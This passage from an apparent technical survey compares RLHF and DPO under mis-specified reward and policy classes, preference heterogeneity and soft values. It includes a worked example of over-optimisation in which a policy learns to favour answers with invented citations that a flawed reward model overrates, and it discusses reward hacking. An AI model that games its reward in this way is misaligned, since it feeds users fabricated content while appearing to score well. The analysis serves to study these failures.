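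A larger $B$ would help, but it also increases the constant hidden in the $O(\cdot)$, which is the number of possible responses times $e^{2B}$. At $n=10{,}000$, the suggested $\beta$ is 0.01. With a uniform reference policy and a reward gap of 1, representing $\pi^*$ then requires $B\ge 50$, so $e^{2B}$ is at least about $10^{43}$.

Changing $\beta$ also changes the objective. In the two-response example, the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ has a value of 0.62. Training with $\beta=0.1$ gives a policy that almost always picks the better response, but its value at $\beta=1$ is 0.31. Nika and colleagues don't count this drop in value because they evaluate policies by expected reward.

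More preference data does not remove the loss caused by a reward class that is too small. DPO avoids this loss at any $\beta$ if the policy class contains $\pi^*$. When the policy class is also too small, the bounds do not show that tuning $\beta$ in DPO can remove the loss.

### When the policy can express what the reward model cannot

The theorem applies only if the policy network can express, as an implicit reward, a function that the reward model can't. This is plausible when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, or when a developer freezes most of the reward model. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues trained every layer of the policy but only the last block and the output layer of the reward model. A reward model's design could also limit it, for example if it is a linear function of another model's frozen features.

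In principle, a bigger reward model can always fix a reward class that is too small. A developer could take a second copy of the policy network, with parameters $\phi$, and use its implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward model. The reward class would then equal the implicit reward class, so it would contain the true reward whenever the policy class contains $\pi^*$. Reward learning would amount to running DPO, and the RL stage would only copy the result into another network.

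Developers can therefore avoid the case where only the reward model is mis-specified if they have the resources to train one with the policy's capacity. This makes the theorem mainly an argument about resources, since DPO uses the full capacity of the policy network without training a second one. The argument is much weaker for developers who already build the reward model from the policy's starting checkpoint, although an ordinary reward model with a single numerical output isn't guaranteed to represent every implicit reward.

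### How optimisation magnifies a reward error

A reward model can look accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because the harm depends on its error on the responses that the trained policy produces, and training makes overrated responses more common. With an unrestricted policy class, the second stage multiplies the optimal probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates that response.

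For example, suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time, and an impressive answer with invented citations 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model has no feature that detects invented citations, and it scores the answers 0, 1 and 2. Only about 0.2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy include the flawed answer, so the error barely affects the fit to the preferences. The second stage gives the following policies:

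| $\beta$ | KL from reference | Probability of flawed answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 17.5% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 58.3% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.005 |

The learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near $\beta=0.3$ and then collapses. The reward model is the same in every row, but its mean squared error on the policy's responses grows about a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom.

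Researchers call the falling part of this curve *over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for language models in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so they could observe the true reward. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The curve changed more regularly with the size of the trained reward model than with the amount of preference data. One would expect this if limited capacity caused part of the error, but the experiment doesn't separate limited capacity from a shortage of data, and either can cause the decline.

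A stronger KL penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only shrinks the set of policies over which a developer maximises the wrong reward. In the table, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a true reward of about 0.62, whereas training on the correct reward at $\beta=0.1$ would give 0.9996. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning drops the KL penalty, but at least one of its examples uses rule-based rewards, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit.

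### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the new policy's responses. After training at $\beta=0.2$, about 83% of sampled pairs would include at least one answer with invented citations, so the labels would clearly show the error. Whether the reward model can correct the error depends on its class. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

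Retraining can improve the policy only up to a limit set by the reward class, and exceeding that limit requires a larger class. In the example with a linear reward model, true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and an unrestricted policy at $\beta=0.1$, the initial fit gives a constant reward, so the policy stays at the reference. If A happens to be slightly more common than B in the next sample, the refitted reward favours A and the next policy produces more A. The log-odds of A against B roughly triple each round at first. The final policy nearly always answers A and has a value of 0.890, the most that any linear reward can achieve.

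### Direct methods over-optimise too

DPO has no separate reward model but still over-optimises, so a separate reward model cannot be the only cause. Both *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cite the 2024 experiments on direct alignment algorithms, in which quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference.

DPO can over-optimise its implicit reward. This could not happen under the conditions of the theorem, because that reward would be exactly right. The decline in the experiments therefore means at least one condition failed. The policy class may have been too small, the data may have been too limited, or the comparisons may have left out responses that the trained policy later produced.

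Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use importance sampling to address the problem of training on a fixed dataset. Importance sampling reweights data from one distribution to stand in for data from another. They report that it reduces over-optimisation, especially when regularisation is weak and the policy moves furthest from the reference. This suggests that a mismatch between the training responses and the policy's responses is part of the problem. It doesn't rule out a policy class that is too small as another cause, because the weighting of comparisons also determines which policy DPO returns in that case.

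### Regret bounds that allow a wrong reward class

Some theory from 2026 examines how an error in the reward class affects *regret*, the value a learner loses compared with the best policy. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a mild error, in which the class misses only a term that depends only on the prompt. For example, if hard prompts get low scores whatever the answer and also tend to get long answers, a reward model that can't represent difficulty may learn to penalize length.

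They compare a model trained on the scores themselves with one trained on the differences between scores for the same prompt. For a finite reward class, their bound for the first model contains a mis-specification term that more data does not remove. The bound for the second model has no such term, because taking differences cancels the prompt's contribution to the scores, as it does in preference data.

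Training on differences also discards information, and with linear rewards neither approach is always better. Lee and colleagues fitted linear scorers to frozen features from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, the scorers trained on differences had lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 responses they reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%. Their theory uses squared losses on numerical scores, so it doesn't directly cover the Bradley-Terry loss.

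Hong and colleagues allow any bounded error. Their learner answers a prompt, observes a noisy numerical reward, refits its reward function by least squares and updates its policy, for $T$ rounds. It adds a bonus to uncertain rewards so that it will try responses it might be underrating. If $\zeta$ is the largest error of the best function in the class and $d$ measures the complexity of the class, their bound on total regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

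$$O\Big(\frac{d+T\zeta^2}{\beta}\Big).$$

Over many rounds, this comes to about $\zeta^2/\beta$ per round, the same quadratic dependence as for small reward errors in RLHF. Exploration matters here because a learner of this kind would eventually try A in the earlier example where people compared only B and C.

However, the theorem can't be quite right as stated. It sets only a minimum for the smoothing parameter $\lambda$ in the definition of $d$, and $d$ falls towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. With $\zeta=0$, a large enough $\lambda$ would then guarantee almost no regret even in the first round, before the learner has observed anything. To avoid this, the bonus has to grow with $\lambda$ and with the accumulated misfit $T\zeta^2$, but the stated bonus doesn't. With a large enough bonus, the standard argument gives a mis-specification term of about $dT\zeta^2/\beta$, which is still quadratic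 in $\zeta$ but larger for more complex reward classes.

Hong and colleagues also extend the result to sequences of $H$ decisions, where the mis-specification term grows with $H^3$. If each token is a decision, a response of 100 tokens multiplies the term by a million, so the bound is uninformative for language models unless the errors are tiny. The learner also receives numerical rewards, not preferences, and requires $\zeta$ in advance, though Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses and selecting among them.

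They leave open the case of heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses have very large errors. Suppose the reference policy produces some worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average learned reward, while the KL divergence is only 0.08. At any ordinary $\beta$, the penalty is negligible compared with that gain, so the second stage trains the policy to produce the worthless response almost every time.

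## When both classes are too small, or no scalar reward fits

If neither class contains its target, both methods learn a wrong reward, and their relative performance depends on how the two classes are related. Shi and colleagues consider three cases: the reward class equals the implicit reward class, lies inside it, or contains it.

### Matching classes give the same policy

If $\mathcal F=\mathcal F_\Pi$ up to a constant for each prompt, the reward model and DPO minimise the same loss over the same functions. Given the same comparisons, they therefore learn the same reward $\hat r$, provided the best fit is unique. DPO's policy is optimal for its implicit reward, so the second stage of RLHF returns the same policy. This argument doesn't use the true reward, so the two methods perform equally well however wrong $\hat r$ is.

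RLHF is therefore no longer protected against a bad mix of comparisons. In the earlier example (true rewards 1, 2 and 0, $\beta=1$ and the 5 : 5 : 50 mix), if the reward model, like DPO, can learn only rewards of the form $(t,-t,0)$, RLHF returns DPO's policy. That policy has a value of 0.84, compared with the 1.15 RLHF reached with an exact reward. Online DPO can break this tie between RLHF and DPO because it changes which pairs people compare.

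Swamy and colleagues had already proved an equivalence of this kind for any number of comparisons and any coverage. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, and requires the reward class to consist of the log-probabilities of the policies in $\Pi$. When they add a reference policy, they must also assume that $\Pi$ contains the policies that fit the data best among all possible policies. This is hard to satisfy in practice. If each response appears in only one comparison, the best fit among all policies gives every rejected response zero probability, which a softmax network cannot do. Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption by building the reference policy into the definition of $\mathcal F_\Pi$.

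Both papers still require the classes to match. Using the same architecture for the policy and the reward model does not guarantee this, because an implicit reward adds up log-ratios over tokens while a reward model scores the whole response at once. The implicit reward class can also change with $\beta$. If limits on the parameters keep the log-ratio of two responses within 4 of its value under the reference policy, DPO can express reward gaps of up to $4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ halves that range but does not change the reward model's range.

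### When one class contains the other

If the reward class lies inside the implicit reward class, the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward the model can learn. RLHF is then equivalent to DPO over a smaller set of policies. DPO fits the preferences at least as well as RLHF, but Shi and colleagues show that either method can produce the better policy.

In the example where DPO wins, they return to true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, with a linear reward class and a policy class that contains every policy except $\pi^*$. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF learns a constant reward and gets 0.667, while DPO can get arbitrarily close to 0.959. Deleting a single policy makes the class only formally too small and leaves DPO without an exact best fit. Deleting a small neighbourhood of $\pi^*$ would avoid that problem and give almost the same values.

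RLHF does better than DPO when the policies are linear and the reward class contains just one function, which gives A, B and C rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The first stage then has nothing to fit, and the second stage produces A 67% of the time, B 9% and C 24%, for a value of 0.729 against DPO's 0.667. Yet this reward fits people's preferences worse than DPO's constant reward. It predicts that C beats B 52% of the time, when the true figure is 27%, and that A beats B 55% of the time, when people are evenly split. RLHF still does better because its reward breaks the tie between A and B, and at $\beta=0.1$ favouring either one is better than staying at the reference policy. At $\beta=1$ the same policy would be worth only 0.49.

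A restriction can also help a reward model that learns from data, which is a more realistic case than a reward class with one member. Suppose the true rewards are again 1, 2 and 0, with $\beta=1$ and the 5 : 5 : 50 mix, but the reward model cannot rank A above B, so $t\le 0$. The unrestricted fit is $t=0.40$ and the loss is convex, so the restricted fit is $t=0$. RLHF stays at the reference policy, with a value of 1.00, while DPO falls to 0.84. The restriction helps here because it encodes correct prior knowledge.

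If instead the reward class contains the implicit reward class, the reward model can fit the preferences better than DPO can. With true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, Shi and colleagues add the function $(2,2,0)$ to the linear rewards. This function doubles the true gap but fits better than a constant, so maximum likelihood selects it. The second stage then puts nearly all the probability on A or B and reaches about 0.890 at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 0.667 for DPO.

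To show that a richer reward class can hurt, Shi and colleagues keep this doubled reward and allow only policies that make A at least $e^{20}$ times as likely as B. DPO stops at that minimum, while RLHF goes to about $e^{40}$ because the doubled reward outweighs the larger KL penalty. The optimal policy under the true reward is almost exactly at the minimum, so RLHF does worse, but only by about 0.000005. They call this overfitting, although the data is unlimited and the cause is the doubled reward.

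A small change to the other example gives a much larger loss. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, $\beta=1$, and people compare A with B one-fifth as often as each of the other pairs. Suppose also that the reward class contains the function $(2,1,0)$ as well as the rewards of the form $(t,-t,0)$. This function correctly ranks C last but swaps A and B. Because few comparisons are between A and B, it has a higher likelihood than every reward that DPO can express. The available policies mostly move probability between A and B, so they gain little from the correct ranking of C, while the swap has its full effect. RLHF ends with a value of 0.58, while DPO ends with 1.10 despite fitting the comparisons less well.

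A developer therefore cannot rely on accuracy on held-out preferences to choose between two imperfect reward models. The choice is probably even harder with real networks, because the reward model and the policy may each express functions that the other cannot. Shi and colleagues do not cover such partly overlapping classes.

### Preferences that no scalar reward generates

The Bradley-Terry model makes log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. With $\ell(y_1,y_2)$ for the log-odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, it requires

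$$\ell(A,C)=\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C).$$

Real preferences can violate this rule. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. No scalar reward can produce this cycle. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses. If nobody compares A with C, the best fit puts A above B and B above C, and it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A loses to C 67% of the time.

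The rule can also fail when everyone agrees on the rewards but the logistic curve is the wrong link between rewards and choices. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. A true gap of 2 then looks like a gap of 1.68. Two such gaps in a row should add up to 3.36, but choices across the combined true gap of 4 look like a gap of 2.65.

Disagreement among raters is probably the most common reason that no scalar reward fits. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that users who each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow it as a group. In one of their examples, half the users give A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, so the model predicts that A beats B about 55% of the time,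 but A actually wins just under 50% of the time. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the model fits labels pooled across raters, though most of their analysis uses it.

When no true reward exists, the reward class is misspecified however large the network. But the argument for matching classes doesn't depend on a true reward, so it still applies. If both classes are unrestricted, they match, and RLHF and DPO return the same policy with the same error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this equivalence to analyse the two methods together. They consider one prompt at a time and assume the policy class is expressive enough to make the best choice for each.

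### What both methods learn from people who disagree

The optimal policy was defined by a true reward, so preferences pooled across users need another standard. Shirali and colleagues use the average reward across users. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards (plus a constant) always ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the preferences. Comparisons determine each user's rewards only up to an added constant. For example, adding 10 to all of one user's rewards leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but it can change which response gives the worst-off user the highest reward.

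RLHF and DPO do not maximise this average. Suppose both responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $D$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb E_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big]=\mathbb E_{y'\sim D}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big].$$

The right side is the *Borda count* of $y$, the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn response. The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

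If all users share one reward and only the link is wrong, the Borda ranking still matches the true ranking, but the gaps between rewards may be the wrong size. When users disagree, the ranking also depends on which responses people compare. In the example above, B has the highest average reward, 5 against 4.5 for A. If C makes up 2% of the sampled responses and A and B are equally common, the learned reward also ranks B above A. If C makes up 4%, the learned reward ranks A above B, even with unlimited data.

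Another of their examples gives no warning at all, because a scalar reward fits the pooled choices perfectly. One group of users strongly prefers long summaries, a group of the same size strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones:

| User group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

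Medium summaries beat each alternative 50.3% of the time, and short and long ones tie. A reward that scores medium summaries 0.013 higher than the others reproduces all these figures. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, both methods write medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the best policy for the average reward would write them less than 2% of the time. The function that generates the pooled preferences is a bad goal here, even though neither class is mis-specified.

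Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The answer that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the sampling distribution produced a different winner.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility.

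Some distortion is unavoidable when each user supplies a single anonymous comparison. Let $\kappa=10$, and suppose about 5% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every response then wins half its comparisons, although A's average utility is five times that of any other response. No method can identify A from such data. Gölz and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\kappa/2$.

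Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and at most of order $\kappa^2$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. Again let $\kappa=10$, and suppose that one user in 5,000 gives B a utility of 1 and A and C a utility of 0, while everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. A beats C in 0.022% of comparisons, and B beats C in 0.025%. If C is sampled about 22,000 times as often as A or B, these rare wins determine the learned reward, which ranks B above A even though A's average utility is 500 times B's. If the reference policy also almost never writes C, and the KL limit allows little more than a choice between A and B, both methods choose B.

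The construction needs compared pairs that look nothing like the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the pairs do come from the reference policy. However, uniform sampling would have the same effect as the construction's extreme sampling if there were thousands of near-copies of C, which makes the construction less far-fetched.

A method without a scalar reward can do better. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time. Even the policy with the highest average utility within that limit therefore beats it at most half the time, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level of about $\kappa/2$.

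*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that, in experiments with conflicting labels, DPO widened the implicit reward gap in favour of the majority's preferred responses, while the gap for the minority's stayed negative and became more so. A matching reward model trained on the same labels would probably do the same.

Two-stage learning has an advantage when the developer knows which type of user gave each label, because the developer can then train a reward model for each type, average the scores and optimise a policy against the average. Shirali and colleagues found a direct loss that also leads to the optimal policy when every type labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct loss that uses the other pairs is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy. The two-stage method, however, requires training and storing several reward models.

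### Does a reward model filter out corrupted labels?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a much more general advantage for RLHF. According to the theorem, when preferences deviate from the Bradley-Terry model by an amount $\gamma$, DPO loses value at least in proportion to $\gamma$, whereas RLHF loses at most in proportion to $\gamma^2$. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains a function within a multiple of $\gamma^2$ of the true reward.

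The part about DPO's reward is sound. The proof treats a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels as coin flips, which turns a preference probability $p$ into $(1-\gamma)p+\gamma/2$. DPO fits the log-odds of this corrupted probability, so it shrinks a reward gap $g$ by about $\gamma\sinh g$. This is the earlier case of people who answer at random, where $\gamma=0.1$ reduced a gap of 2 to 1.68.

But a flexible reward model trained on the same labels also learns 1.68. The assumption guarantees that the class contains a more accurate reward, but maximum likelihood won't select it because it fits the corrupted labels less well. Guo says that a rich enough class absorbs the first-order error, but doesn't give a mechanism. Extra capacity only lets the model match the corrupted probabilities more closely. Assuming that training returns the accurate reward would mean assuming nearly the whole conclusion.

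A counterexample needs only two responses. If both classes are unrestricted, the reward class contains the true reward, so the assumption holds. The classes also match, so both methods return the same policy, which cannot satisfy both halves of the theorem when $\gamma$ is small. With true rewards of 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the loss in regularised value from 0.0064 to 0.0017 and the loss in expected reward alone from 0.076 to 0.038. For both methods, the loss in regularised value is quadratic in $\gamma$ and the loss in expected reward is first-order.

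Guo's simulations favour RLHF. With 500 items and $\gamma=0.1$, the widest reward model led to an expected reward of 0.886, against 0.824 for DPO, and the two were almost equal without corruption. The theorem doesn't explain this gap. The reward network may have smoothed out noise in a limited set of comparisons, which would be a finite-sample effect.

### Does a badly aligned reference policy break the equivalence?

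Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy gives the worse response a much higher probability. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 5%. The optimal policy raises this only to 12.5%, because raising it further would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward.

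DPO stops at 12.5%, where RLHF does, although Yang and colleagues claim it would keep pushing past that point. Their proof takes the optimal policy, makes the better response slightly more likely, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the labels that favour the better response, and under the Bradley-Terry model 27% of labels favour the worse one. At the optimal policy, the 73% of labels for the better response each push with a weight of 0.27, and the other 27% each push back with a weight of 0.73, so the two effects cancel.

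If the labels always favoured the better response, DPO would keep pushing that response's probability towards 100%, regardless of the quality of the reference policy. Starting from a reference policy that gives the better response 95%, for example, it would push past the optimal 98%. A reward model trained on such labels would also keep increasing the reward gap between the two responses without limit. The half of the proof that shows equivalence under a good reference policy uses Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the two halves assume different labels. Yang and colleagues concede that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours.

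They also argue that DPO's gradient shrinks before the policy favours the better response. The weight on a label preferring that response starts at one half, whatever the reference policy is, and shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference towards that response. In the example, it falls to 0.05 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With $\beta=0.1$ it would still be 0.43, so the size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$.

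Yang and colleagues tested their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct from deliberately misaligned reference policies. CPO adds a margin to the DPO loss that pushes the policy harder towards the preferred response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. A stronger push evidently helps when the reference policy is bad. But CPO creates that push by changing the objective, and a developer could add a similar term to two-stage RLHF, which the experiment did not include.

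## Whether good policies are harder to represent than rewards

Developers now often build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, so size alone no longer suggests which is more likely to be mis-specified. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is, because its task is harder at the same scale. While a reward model scores a finished response, a policy writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to the first token has to reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

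### What each next-token probability must encode

The closed form for $\pi^*$ gives the probability of whole responses, and adding these up gives the next-token probabilities. Let $s$ be a prompt together with the tokens written so far, and let $\pi(s)$ be the probability that a policy begins its response with those tokens. Summing the closed form over every response that begins this way gives

$$\pi^*(s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{Z}\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

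where the average is over the ways the reference policy might complete $s$. The *soft value* puts this average on the scale of rewards:

$$v(s)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

Now add one more token $a$ and divide the probability of the longer text by that of the shorter one. The result is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{v(sa)-v(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

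The soft value of a finished response is its reward. For unfinished text, the soft value follows from the values one token later:

$$v(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{v(sa)/\beta}.$$

$v(s)$ is close to the average reward of the reference policy's continuations when $\beta$ is large, and close to the highest reward any continuation can reach when $\beta$ is small.

The recursion starts from the finished responses and works backwards through every possible continuation. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that it matches reward functions one-to-one with sets of next-token scores. Computing the reward from the scores takes only a subtraction at each token, which a computer can do for all tokens in parallel, but computing the scores from the reward requires the whole backward recursion. Swamy and colleagues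 make the same point about DPO, whose network has to learn the soft values even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

The correspondence holds for unrestricted functions, so a large enough network could store every soft value. But the soft values may be much more complicated than the reward, which matters when the network's size is limited. Unlike the reward, they also depend on the reference policy.

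### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise, whatever the first token was. The reference policy picks A and B equally often. It follows A with a good token 90% of the time and B with a good token 10% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, a good ending has a weight of $e^{2}\approx7.39$, so

$$v(A)=0.5\log(0.9\times7.39+0.1)\approx0.95,\qquad v(B)=0.5\log(0.1\times7.39+0.9)\approx0.25.$$

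The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(0.95-0.25)/0.5}\approx4.1$, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. The policy has to account for the first token even though a reward model can ignore it, because a good ending after B departs further from the reference policy and so incurs a larger KL penalty.

Now suppose the policy network can identify a good second token but can't predict how the reference policy will continue, so it leaves the first token at 50%. The optimal policy is then outside the policy class, even though the reward is very simple. The table compares the two methods with unlimited data and pairs sampled from the reference policy.

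| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimal | RLHF, first token fixed | DPO, first token fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, good | 1 | 45% | 79% | 49% | 49% |
| A, bad | 0 | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B, good | 1 | 5% | 9% | 23% | 42% |
| B, bad | 0 | 45% | 11% | 27% | 8% |
| Regularised value | | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Both methods lose 0.12 to the restriction, and DPO loses another 0.08. In about 69% of the comparisons between different responses, the two responses are "A, good" and "B, bad". DPO has to give them an implicit reward gap near 1, but with the first token fixed it can hardly raise the probability of "A, good". It therefore makes "B, bad" too rare. DPO's policy gets slightly more reward than the optimal policy, 0.91 against 0.88, but has a much larger KL penalty.

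### When the soft values are intractable

For some tasks, no network of reasonable size could compute the next-token probabilities. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs distributions in which a program can score any finished string quickly, but the next-symbol probabilities would reveal whether a logical formula has a solution. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but computer scientists believe that deciding whether one exists is hard. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, a model that computes next-symbol probabilities, as ordinary language models do, can't fit these distributions unless its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. More data and longer training don't remove this requirement.

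This is the strongest formal reason to expect policy mis-specification where the reward is realisable, but the KL penalty limits how far it applies to RLHF. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a program can sample from $\pi^*$ exactly by drawing responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability $e^{(r^*-1)/\beta}$. On average this takes at most $e^{1/\beta}$ attempts, which is about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A network can't make 22,000 attempts before each token, but this bound doesn't grow with response length. And if the reference policy solves a problem only once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ solves it only 0.002% of the time, so failing to represent $\pi^*$ on that problem loses almost nothing.

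Lin and colleagues also show that models with hidden intermediate variables avoid the limit but can no longer score a finished string efficiently. A language model that reasons in text before it answers is similar, so it could represent good policies more easily. However, DPO needs the probability of each compared response. If the comparisons cover only the final answers, that probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to the answer.

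At small $\beta$, a policy can also be nearly optimal by always writing the same good response, even if $\pi^*$ spreads its probability over many. A reward model for factual accuracy may have to judge any claim that a response might contain, while a policy can make only the claims it gets right. Two-stage RLHF with a good reward model can learn such a simple policy, whereas DPO also has to fit the comparisons between all the other responses.

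### The generation-verification hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO should agree when the reward and policy classes match, yet RLHF usually does better in practice, even when both networks have the same architecture. Their explanation is that checking a response is often easier than writing one. Training on preferences then finds a fairly simple reward model (a *verifier*), and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple verifiers, whereas DPO has to search among all the policies in the class.

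Versions of this argument in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner infers a reward from demonstrations, go back at least to 2000. These versions depended on the reward class being much smaller than the policy class. Swamy and colleagues can't assume this, because their matching reward and policy classes contain equally many functions. They rely instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both.

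Their supporting theorem applies to any subset of the reward class. RLHF returns the best-fitting policy among those that are optimal for some reward in the subset, if two conditions hold. The second stage must find the exact optimum for the fitted reward, and the implicit reward of that best-fitting policy must also lie in the subset. The theorem doesn't require the rewards in the subset to be simple, and it doesn't show that training would pick simple ones, so the evidence for that part of the hypothesis is experimental.

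Shi and colleagues treat Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis as a case of policy mis-specification, but the two predict different outcomes with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of RLHF to vanish, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. Under policy mis-specification, the loss from a policy class that is too small would remain however much data was available.

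### Summarisation with one optimiser

Swamy and colleagues tested the hypothesis on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons to train both a DPO policy and a reward model from each resulting checkpoint.

To avoid comparing two different optimisers, they also used DPO's loss for the second stage of RLHF. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They call this online DPO, though they sampled all the summaries once at the start and took the labels from the reward model. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the final policies on 600 prompts.

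The two-stage route consistently beat DPO, by 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate across the amounts of preference data tested. Running the second stage on top of a finished DPO policy improved it without new human labels, and did better than a second pass of DPO over the original data. The improvement also appeared in a combined measure of fit to the data and divergence from the reference policy, so it was not just an artifact of the judge.

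Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** Both routes used the same penalty towards the policy that training started from, so a difference in regularisers can't account for the whole gap. They also point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO had narrowed the gap in earlier work without closing it.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might help the optimiser even if they contain no new information about preferences. Adding prompts from the first training stage nearly tripled the data for the second stage of RLHF, but barely changed the win rate.
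- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many sources. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human dataset with pairs from a single policy, labelled by GPT-4o. The second stage still improved the DPO policy.
- **Better generalisation.** The reward model did predict held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept this difference but say it needs an explanation of its own, since the gap was already there on data like the training set.

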